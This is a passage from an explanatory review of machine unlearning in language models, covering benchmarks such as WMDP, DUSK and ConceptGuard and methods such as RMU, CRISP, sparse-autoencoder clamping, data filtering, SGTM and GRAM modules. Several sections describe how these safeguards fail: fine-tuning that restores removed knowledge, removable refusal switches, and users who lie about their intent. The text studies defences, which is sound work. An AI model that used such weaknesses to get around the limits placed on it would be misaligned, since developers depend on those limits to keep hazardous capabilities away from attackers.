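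These experiments are less convincing than the correlations. One rewrite took a sentence about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends and added the names of the spell, the friends, the house and the battle. A model could score better by repeating these added facts. The starting values after gradient ascent are also the opposite of what the negative correlation predicts, since high-scoring prompts began with more correct recall than low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13). The change of sign deserves attention, but establishing its cause would take experiments that control the connections during training.

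### Facts that share a document

Facts can also be connected by appearing in the same document. Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove its article about an earthquake from a model, and Wikipedia describes the same earthquake. A model trained without the article would still get the earthquake's date from Wikipedia, so the developer should keep the date if the target is the article. If the target is the earthquake, the developer should remove the date and the Wikipedia page too.

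*DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for overlapping documents, adopts the first interpretation. Its sets of documents describe some of the same facts in different styles, but each set also has unique facts. When a model is asked to forget one set, a good method should remove what only that set contained and keep what the others also support. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones. The distinction is easy to draw in DUSK because its makers know where every fact appears, which developers rarely know for a model trained on much of the web.

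Facts can be connected even when no other document repeats them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught language models the same 862 facts about fictitious people but arranged them differently in the training text. Some models saw each fact in its own text, some saw paragraphs that summarised everything about one person in flowing prose, and some saw paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact. The team then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts and, in a further test, everything about ten people, so that the forget set matched whole paragraphs.

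Each attempt's score measures how much else the model kept as it forgot more of the target, so higher is better. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost the target and the other facts at the same rate, so the method was not selective.

| Training text | Forget set | Llama2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama2-7B, task vector | Gemma2-2B, gradient ascent | Gemma2-2B, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
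| One fact per text | Scattered facts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mixed paragraphs | Scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mixed paragraphs | Whole paragraphs | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence | Scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

(The task-vector method trains a copy of the model intensively on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.)

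When the facts shared sentences, three of the four attempts to remove scattered facts harmed everything else about as much as the facts they targeted. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most or all of the difference on Llama and nearly two thirds of it on Gemma. The facts and the list of ones to forget were the same in both cases. Mentioning a person's birthplace and job in one sentence doesn't bring the two closer in meaning, but it made removing one without the other harder. Some of the entanglement researchers measure may therefore come from how people write, and would be different in a model that had learned the same facts from other texts.

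The effect was weaker in a second dataset, about fictitious authors, where gradient ascent still scored 0.58 on mixed paragraphs. All these models learned the facts in a short period of extra training, so the result may not carry over to facts learned in a model's main training. If it does, ordinary biographies are a problem, because they routinely put family, work and birthplace in the same sentence. Some celebrities may want a model to forget their family details while others would rather it kept them, as Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri point out, so a developer can't know in advance which sentences to split.

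## Dangerous skills and their legitimate uses

A reader can usually tell whether a sentence belongs to a subject, such as a novel or a person's life, from what the sentence is about. But a sentence belongs to a skill, such as breaking into computers, if it would help someone do it, and that depends on what the person already knows.

Dual-use concepts have both harmful and legitimate uses, depending on the user's purpose. A locksmith and a burglar may open a lock with exactly the same movements, but the locksmith has the owner's permission. A company that tests its staff with a fake invoice sends much the same email as a fraudster would. A developer who wants to remove only the harmful use from a model may find that both uses rely on the same knowledge.

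Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks by how hard it is to trace the target to particular training examples. Single records are the easiest, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents, and then knowledge whose danger depends on context. Abilities that come from combining other abilities, such as language and reasoning, are the hardest because no identifiable set of examples produced them. The skills that worry developers most tend to fall into the last two groups.

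### How WMDP draws the line

WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that much of the field uses, sorts knowledge into three levels.

| Level | Biology | Computing | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | What mitochondria do | That ransomware is a type of malware | The model keeps it |
| Expert | Expert-level virology | Groundwork for finding software flaws | The developer removes it |
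| Hazardous | How to make a bioweapon | How to attack a power grid | It goes once the expert level has gone |

The questions cover only the middle level. Li and colleagues couldn't publish questions from the hazardous level, because the list would help attackers. Instead, they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it. Where a part also had defensive uses, they tried to replace it with one that was mainly offensive. Developing the questions cost more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

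Developers who use WMDP deliberately target expert knowledge, which is different from the danger they want to prevent. Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may be harmless, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They trust low scores more, because a model without the expert knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon.

They also checked whether performance on the two levels changes together. During development they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Both of their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that removing the middle level also removes some of the hazardous level. It doesn't show whether a developer could remove the hazardous level and keep the middle one, which is what a virologist would want.

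The cybersecurity forget set comes closer to defining a skill. Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for hacking terms, asked a language model to rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept only those that scored 9 or higher. A passage counted as offensive if it gave enough detail for someone to carry out an operation, so a textbook that only discussed hacking didn't qualify. They drew the retain set from separate searches for topics such as databases and operating systems. Passages with middling scores therefore went into neither set, although these are the borderline cases where an unlearning method most needs help.

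After unlearning with CUT, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr still scored 64.6% on college biology, compared with 65.3% before, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. A larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 45.8% to 29.2% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, losing about 80% of its lead over guessing. It also fell from 84% to 46% on an ordinary computer security exam, losing about 64% of its lead, a decline that anyone relying on the model to protect a network would have noticed.

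### Why chemistry stayed in

Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions too, but used them only to measure what models know. They weren't confident that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They don't report trying it, but their judgement seems sensible. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions in their preprint test general knowledge of materials and their properties. They also note that questions within one area, such as synthesis, vary widely in how hazardous they are.

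They judged each subject differently. In biology, they think some knowledge is mainly offensive, such as the history of weapons programmes, and that a model could lose it without becoming much worse at medicine. Most cybersecurity knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers, so they recommend pairing unlearning with other safeguards. These differences depend on how many other people need the same knowledge, not on how sharply the three subjects can be defined.

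### The recombination argument

Some researchers doubt that unlearning can remove a dangerous skill at all. Barez and colleagues make the case most fully, and it has four steps:

1. A dangerous skill combines several components.
2. The components have benign uses, so the developer has to keep them.
3. A capable model can recombine the components it keeps.
4. So the developer can't remove the skill while the components stay.

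For example, a model that has forgotten how to exploit software flaws may still understand programming, and could work the exploits out again.

Other critics of unlearning make the same point about facts that follow from other facts. A developer who wants to remove such a fact but keep the facts that support it can either stop the model from drawing inferences, which ruins it, or teach it to reason normally except from those supporting facts to the removed one. A network could learn this exception in principle, but training tends to favour simple rules, so the exception might fail when someone rephrases the question.

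The first premise is true of most skills, and Li and colleagues rely on it too, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If a skill needs all of its components, removing one is enough to disable it. The second premise therefore has to be that every component has benign uses, not just most of them. If one component has none, the developer can remove it and leave the rest alone.

A skill is harder to remove if it can be learned in more than one way. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one route to a harmful result may find another. The developer would then have to remove something from every route, as with a family relationship that can be inferred from several different pairs of facts.

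The second premise is strong for cybersecurity and weaker for parts of biology, if Li and colleagues are right. It is also a matter of degree. Historians and arms inspectors have good reasons to ask about old weapons programmes, but they are few compared with the people who ask about vaccines. Barez and colleagues add that the model itself can use such knowledge, since a coding assistant that has forgotten what a security flaw looks like may be worse at avoiding one in the programs it writes.

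Developers can reduce the harm that unlearning does to legitimate users. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the edited model and giving the original to approved people, such as virologists and security professionals. A developer might also keep dual-use knowledge in a removable module. With either approach, the developer judges who is asking instead of what the knowledge is for, which is often easier. But the developer then has to verify people's identities and intentions, and a student or an amateur with a good reason may be denied access.

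The third premise depends on what kind of component is missing. Barez and colleagues survey the field and don't report an experiment of their own in which a model rebuilds a hazardous skill. A model that can multiply can work out that 91 isn't prime, but it can't deduce a stranger's phone number. Finding software flaws is more like the arithmetic, because the flaws follow from the code and a model that reads code well can look for them. Much of what specialists in laboratory biology know comes from experiments, including which approaches failed, and is harder to work out by reasoning. Recombination is therefore a bigger problem for unlearning cybersecurity than for unlearning biology. The problem grows as models get better at reasoning, though even a very good reasoner can't deduce most measurements.

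A developer may not need to make recombination impossible. Suppose a harmful project takes eight steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The model then completes the whole project 66% of the time. If unlearning lowers its success on two of the steps to 30%, the figure falls to about 7%. This assumes the steps are independent and the user gets only one try. Someone who can tell when a step has gone wrong can ask again or look up the answer elsewhere, so unlearning will hold back a novice more than an expert. Holding back novices is still useful, because one of the main threats Li and colleagues describe is that AI will lower the barrier to entry.

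There is a little evidence on whether a model can lose a composite ability but keep its components. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn physics. Its physics score fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while its mathematics score fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Because physics relies on mathematics, this is a counterexample to the argument, but a weak one, since Zephyr was only slightly better than guessing at mathematics to begin with and so had little to recombine. When the team removed law instead, the model's score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

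The argument holds for skills that a model can assemble entirely from common knowledge and reasoning. It is much less convincing for skills that depend on rare knowledge that the model can't deduce and few legitimate users need. "Dangerous skills" includes both kinds, and a result for one is little evidence about the other.

### One concept, two purposes

Most benchmarks can't detect whether a model has lost the harmful use of a concept and kept the legitimate one, because their forget and retain sets cover different concepts. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a test that uses the same concepts in both sets. It contains 2,583 pairs of texts, each with one harmful and one benign use of the same dual-use concept. For disinformation, for example, one text is a fake news story and the other explains how to recognise fake news. The pairs cover 68 concepts, and the most common are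 cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103).

The harmful texts came from an existing collection of unsafe answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-5 named the concept behind each text, and two graduate students checked about 1,000 of these labels. Their agreement on whether a concept was dual-use was high for a question about purpose, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5 then wrote a benign text to match each harmful one.

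Kale and Harris trained each model on both halves of the pairs, then applied an unlearning method to the harmful half. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and the answers to benign questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The separation for a concept $c$, and the overall separation, are

$$\mathrm{Sep}(c) = \mathrm{Help}(c) - \mathrm{Harm}(c), \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{Sep}(c)$$

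where $w_c$ is the share of all questions that concern $c$. A model that always helps with benign requests and never with harmful ones would score 1.

They tested four methods on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. Two are the familiar gradient ascent and RMU, which here also used the benign texts as a retain set. SimNPO directly penalises the probability of harmful responses. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of the words it should forget. The table gives results for the two models on which the team also trained comparison models.

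| Version | Qwen 3B: harm | Help | Separation | Llama 8B: harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
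| Trained to refuse | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign half only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The model in the last row never saw the harmful texts during this extra training, so it serves as the reference model. RMU, the best of the four methods, achieved about half the reference model's separation. RMU improved with model size in the Qwen family (0.26, 0.37, 0.53), but so did the original models (0.22, 0.27, 0.38).

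Opposite failures can produce similar separation scores, so the score should be read alongside the average helpfulness and harmfulness behind it. Qwen 7B scored 0.08 after training on both halves, because it was about equally willing to help with harmful and benign requests. After gradient ascent it scored −0.03, because it was hardly useful for either. The overall score also doesn't depend on how harmful and benign questions are paired. Every concept has equal numbers of each, so the sum reduces to average helpfulness minus average harmfulness, as Kale and Harris acknowledge. Only the scores for individual concepts show whether a model can distinguish harmful from benign uses of a concept such as encryption.

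Those separation scores depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On Qwen 3B, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the top three for every method. Automation was in the bottom three for every method on Llama, but in the top three for three of the four methods on Qwen.

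This applies only to the ranking of concepts, because the choice of method still made a large difference to the overall level. The four methods also started from the same trained model and were tested with the same questions and judge, which would make their rankings more alike. Still, if some concepts had a cleaner line between harmful and benign use, we would expect them to separate well in both Qwen and Llama, and the two models differed. It is hard to say from two models how general this is, but a developer probably shouldn't assume that a concept that separated well in one model will do so in the next.

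### Forgetting or judging intent

A model could do well on ConceptGuard by forgetting the knowledge that a harmful request calls for. It could also do well without forgetting anything, by recognising that the request is harmful and declining it.

Results from the comparison models suggest that the test mostly rewards learning when to refuse, rather than removing knowledge. The refusal-trained model learned from the benign texts plus the harmful prompts paired with short refusals. This training didn't try to remove knowledge, yet the model separated harmful from legitimate uses better than any unlearning method did. The reference model started as an ordinary chat model, which had very likely read about fraud and hacking in its original training. Its low harm score is therefore better explained by how it learned to respond than by a lack of knowledge.

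Kale and Harris told the harmfulness judge to reward any abstention, so a refusal such as "I can't help with that" earns about the same score as a response that shows no knowledge of the subject. How harmful an answer seemed also depended on the judges' instructions. Agreement between the judges and the two students averaged 0.44 with the first version of the prompts, which included examples, and 0.72 with a version that relied on explicit criteria.

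Kale and Harris say that the refusal-trained model is only a reference point, and that their evaluation doesn't test whether a capability has been removed. This matters when someone lies about their intent, because a fraudster who claims to be a security trainer may get help from a model that responds according to apparent intent, but not from one that lacks the capability. ConceptGuard doesn't include disguised requests of this kind.

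Kale and Harris want unlearning to prevent the harmful applications of a concept and preserve the benign ones. Deletion can do this only to the extent that the two uses need different knowledge. If they need the same knowledge, the only option left is to judge each request. In ConceptGuard the two uses often need different knowledge, because many of the benign texts are defensive or educational, and spotting fake news takes different abilities from writing it. The harmful and benign texts also differ in style, since GPT-3.5 wrote one set and GPT-5 the other, so a model might separate them partly on that basis.

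The benchmark leaves out concepts that are harmful in themselves, such as bioterrorism. Its poor results are evidence that unlearning struggles with fraud and disinformation, where legitimate and harmful knowledge overlap most. They are only weak evidence against using it to remove rare, specialised knowledge with few benign uses, where it is most likely to work.

### Looking for the skill among a model's features

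If a model represented dangerous knowledge separately from related harmless knowledge, sparse autoencoder features might show it. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove the biology knowledge tested by WMDP from two small Google models by changing features one at a time. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. That left 172 of the 1,273 questions for Gemma-2B.

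One useful feature responded to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Researchers tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still chose the right answer with more than 99% confidence. They then forced the feature to a negative value whenever it became active, which pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction. At about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with the same confidence, and it answered incorrectly for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices. This barely reduced the model's ability to predict general text.

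The intervention worked, but the feature clearly isn't about weapons. A developer who used it would be suppressing the concept of natural selection to remove an answer about bats. Farrell and colleagues checked for side effects on ordinary web text and on exam questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. They accurately describe the side effects as minimal outside biology, but a biology student would notice if the model had trouble with evolution.

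To remove more of the knowledge, the team had to change more features. Changing 10 to 20 at once considerably lowered the score on the hazardous questions. At similar levels of forgetting, it lowered scores on unrelated exams more than RMU did, but did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text. The team also tried pushing the activations in random directions whenever the chosen features became active. This worked much less well than changing the features on one model, but just as well on the other, which suggests that the features in the second model served mainly to detect biology, and that any large disturbance made when they were active would have caused the forgetting.

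*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses separate features to detect biology and to change the model's response. The program checks ten biology features in Gemma-2-2B. If any of them passes a threshold, it sets a different feature, one associated with refusals, to a large negative value. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing, while accuracy on unrelated exams of the same kind fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 31.5% without lowering it on the unrelated exams.

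This is a detector with a switch attached, and it is more like Copilot's filter than like forgetting. Both studies leave the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still there. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can remove the switch.

### CRISP

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, used features to change the weights themselves. Their method first compares how active each feature is on the forget text and on the retain text. From the features that are active much more often on the forget text, it keeps those for which

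$$\rho(f) = \frac{A(f,\ \text{forget text})}{A(f,\ \text{retain text}) + \epsilon} \ge 3$$

where $A$ is the feature's total activation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It then trains the model to keep these features quiet on the forget text, while holding its activations on the retain text close to their original values. A third term protects the model's ability to write sensibly about the subject, using 20 harmless sentences on topics such as how vaccines work.

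The table compares CRISP with ELM and RMU on biology, using Llama 3.1 8B. "Ordinary biology" means high-school and college exams. Fluency is scored from 0 to 2 on harmless biology prompts.

| Version | Hazardous biology (%) | Ordinary biology (%) | General exam (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
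| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

CRISP made the model forget the most and damaged ordinary biology knowledge the least, improving on the earlier feature methods. Its advantage was smaller in cybersecurity, where RMU lowered the hazardous score to 33.7% and CRISP to 29.4%, and both barely affected ordinary computer science knowledge. Even with CRISP, the model lost over a third of its fluency on harmless biology prompts.

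The features that Ashuach and colleagues' method suppresses share a subject, infectious disease. In Llama, their labels include viral infections in mammals, the spread of infectious disease, and the function of immune cells. In Gemma-2-2B, they include vaccines and the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. These are ordinary medical topics, and none of the labels mentions misuse. Ashuach and colleagues argue that their method separates harmful concepts from benign ones, but the labels suggest a more modest result.

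The selection rule is likely to suppress knowledge that has legitimate uses. Suppose a vaccine feature has a total activation of 900 on the forget text, which consists of specialist virology papers, and 200 on the retain text, which consists of general biology with the sensitive topics filtered out. Its ratio is 4.5, so it qualifies for suppression. It would still qualify if every one of those virology papers were about saving lives, because the rule compares activations on two collections of text and doesn't account for how anyone might use them.

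Some features also mix themes. One of Gemma's suppressed features was labelled as being about flowers but also responded to text about how viruses copy themselves. Another, labelled as being about financial crises, responded to text about poisonings and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have blended related concepts, or that the automatic labels may describe only part of what the features do.

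CRISP could in principle distinguish uses of the same feature, because it suppresses features only on the forget text. The vaccine feature could stay active when a patient asks about side effects but be suppressed in a specialist paper. The training includes few examples of that difference, because the retain text leaves out most of the relevant medicine and the 20 harmless sentences can cover only a small part of it. The high-school and college biology exams don't test for it either, since CUT had already preserved those subjects fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues report no separate score for virology, where CUT did the most harm.

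## Building the boundary in during training

CRISP and most of the other methods described so far start with a finished model and have to work with whatever divisions it already has. A developer who controls training can decide in advance where knowledge of a subject will go. They can leave the material out, or have the model learn it in a part that they can later remove.

### Leaving the material out

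In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dual-use biology out of the training text, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model had picked out of the WMDP biology forget set, and keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms. A small classifier then scores the others, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

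The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the WMDP biology test, but their general abilities weren't measurably reduced. When the team tried to teach the missing material back, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt.

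However, the tests of what the models still knew left out the subjects most in doubt. The general exam excluded all biology, and the test of harmless biology covered only high-school and college courses. O'Brien and colleagues dropped virology and medical genetics from the biology test because those topics overlap with WMDP. That is reasonable for checking that harmless knowledge survived, but earlier methods did the most collateral damage in virology, so the results don't show whether filtering does better there.

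### Choosing which weights learn

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, lets the developer choose which weights learn from which examples. In its simplest form, the update to weight $j$ after example $x$ is

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

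where $L$ is the prediction error, $\eta$ is the step size, and the mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from this example and 0 if it may not. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction. (Cloud and colleagues apply their masks a little differently, to the error signal as it travels back through the activations.)

One of their experiments shows that this can create a boundary where ordinary training doesn't. They used a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 learns a code that also works for 5 to 9, presumably because all digits share similar strokes. Cloud and colleagues instead trained on all ten digits, but sent what the network learned from 0 to 4 into the first 16 numbers and what it learned from 5 to 9 into the last 16, with a penalty on large values. When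 another network tried to rebuild the pictures from the last 16 numbers alone, it succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Nothing about the shapes of the digits suggests a division between 4 and 5, so the boundary came entirely from the training.

The boundary is less predictable when the target is a word. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that, in 13 of its 20 layers, whatever it learned from predicting the word "California" went into a single coordinate of the activations. After training, the words that lined up best with that coordinate included "Sacramento", but also "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". They take this as evidence that the method captures a broader concept than the labelled word, an effect they call absorption. This is useful if the developer's labels are incomplete, but a developer who wanted to remove California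 and keep Texas would find some of both in that coordinate.

### How selective gradient masking works

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They tested it by training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. In each layer they reserved a small group of weights for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. How training then handles a text depends on how the developer has labelled it.

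| Label | While the model predicts | While the model learns | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All weights take part | Updates to the ordinary weights become zero | Biology weights |
| Not biology | The biology weights become zero | Ordinary training | Ordinary weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | Ordinary training | Both |

The middle row teaches the model to manage without its biology weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero permanently.

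Unlabelled text could weaken this boundary, because any biology in it can change the ordinary weights. Absorption limits this effect. Once the labelled articles have trained the reserved weights to predict biology well, those weights also respond to unlabelled biology passages, and most of the further learning happens in them. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each kind of text changed each group of weights. Even with the masks off, target text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the ordinary ones.

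They also measured how much Spanish leaked through in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is a favourable case because most of its words don't appear in English stories, whereas an article on medicine may share much of its vocabulary with one on biology.

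The Wikipedia experiment is a better test of an unclear boundary. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each result, so a higher number means a greater loss of knowledge.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Other subjects |
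|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

(The negative numbers arise because the filtered models spent the same total computing on fewer subjects.)

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the better trade-off, because it lost less other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting when they compared the models throughout training. The trade-off is harder to judge from the final figures, where SGTM left a fifth as much biology as the weak filter by this measure but removed far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Some of that lost knowledge must be biology from medical articles. A developer might want that biology removed, but the scores don't separate its loss from the loss of ordinary medicine.

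A compartment can also be too small or too isolated to learn its subject well. Before the team deleted the biology weights, the model was already 85% behind on biology, so it would have been of little use to an approved biologist. A version with more reserved neurons and looser masks was 30% behind before deletion and 88% behind afterwards.

### Whether disentangling a model makes it easier to edit

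SGTM also allowed a direct test of the common assumption that unlearning does more collateral damage when the target is entangled with the knowledge worth keeping. Earlier studies had changed the data or the unlearning algorithm, which made it hard to tell what caused differences in damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept both fixed and changed the model.

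They trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. Biology made up about 3.7% of the tokens. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent group, and everything else was the retain set. Here the team kept the biology weights instead of deleting them, because they wanted SGTM only for its effect on how knowledge was organised in the models.

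To measure entanglement, they turned 1,024 passages from each group into points, by averaging the activations in the model's final layer. They then compared the clouds of points in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the clouds' averages, after a transformation that also makes differences in shape count.
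- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points would have to move along each line to turn one cloud into the other.

All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM training rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two groups of three. Biology also separated from the adjacent subjects, by about two-thirds as much. The adjacent subjects moved slightly away from the retain set, although SGTM had treated the two alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, since medical articles contain unlabelled biology.

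The team then ran three unlearning methods on every model, using no information about how the model had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on the words the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation pushes the weights as far as it can from their old values while training on the retain set. RMU scrambles activations. The team compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct next token roughly two-thirds of its earlier probability.

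| Method | Damage to other subjects: most entangled model compared with most disentangled | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

This is the best evidence so far that a boundary built in during training can reduce collateral damage. It is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models split into the same two groups as before. The RMU result is less clear, because the model with only 20% SGTM did about as well as the disentangled ones, and RMU did so little damage to begin with that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. Adjacent subjects matter most for a blurred concept, and only one of the three methods showed a clear benefit for them.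 None of the methods had adjacent articles in its retain set, so nothing directly protected those subjects.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change only entanglement. They changed it by training the models differently, which may have altered other properties too. For example, SGTM gathers biology knowledge into a small set of weights, so the models also differed in where they stored that knowledge.

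### Whether it helps to know the location

Other researchers have tested location separately, by choosing where the model stores the knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about fictitious authors that it should keep. They then taught it the facts to forget while allowing only a random 10% of its value vectors, which active neurons add to the residual stream, to change. They ran four unlearning methods on two models, editing either the vectors that had learned the facts to forget or an equal number that hadn't. Editing the vectors that had learned the facts gave no significant advantage in any comparison. Apparently, an edit elsewhere in the model could cancel the facts' effect just as well.

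In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights and measured how accurately three existing methods targeted those weights. A score of 0.5 means that a method changes the right weights no more than other weights. The best of the three scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller of two models, even though it stopped the model from giving most of them. A simple method that was given the location of the weights scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses came back after further training on other people's details.

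The two results can both be true, because an edit in the wrong place may hide a fact without making it hard to recover. But Lee and colleagues tested location more fairly, by running the same algorithm in both places, whereas Boglioni and colleagues compared their informed method mainly with different algorithms. For phone and licence numbers, the best uninformed method was just as resistant to recovery as the informed one.

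While setting up the test, Boglioni and colleagues also found that some methods did poorly when they had to forget one person's email address and keep another's, so the team always used different kinds of detail in the forget and retain sets. Those methods struggled with this boundary even though it is clear whose address is whose and the two addresses were in separate weights. The team suggests that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to particular weights or modules from the start, so that nobody has to search for it later.

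### Modules with an off switch

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, does this for whole subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each subject to every layer of a language model. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the shared core, which is always on, and each other $E_i$ is a module that the developer can switch on ($m_i = 1$) or off ($m_i = 0$). When the model reads a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text, and the virology module always learns from it. The core learns from only some of these papers. On general text, the core learns as usual, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it gets used to working either way.

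The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had a module that could be switched on or off, so one training run gave 16 versions of the model. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and general performance hardly changed. The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between models with a subject and models without it widened as the models grew, although the team trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

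Roland and colleagues score each result by how far through training an ordinary model would match it. In a smaller test on children's stories sorted by topic, a model with one topic removed scored 0.61, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. A model that knows nothing specific about a topic can therefore do as well on it as an ordinary model three-fifths of the way through training, because most of what a model needs to predict a story isn't specific to the topic.

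GRAM's clearest advantage came when the team labelled only half of the data. Filtering let the unlabelled papers through, and the model scored 0.85 on the forgotten subjects. With GRAM the score was 0.60, probably because of absorption. When all the data was labelled, a simpler design, a filtered model with a small add-on for each subject, did about as well. But unlike GRAM's modules, the add-ons worked less well when several ran together.

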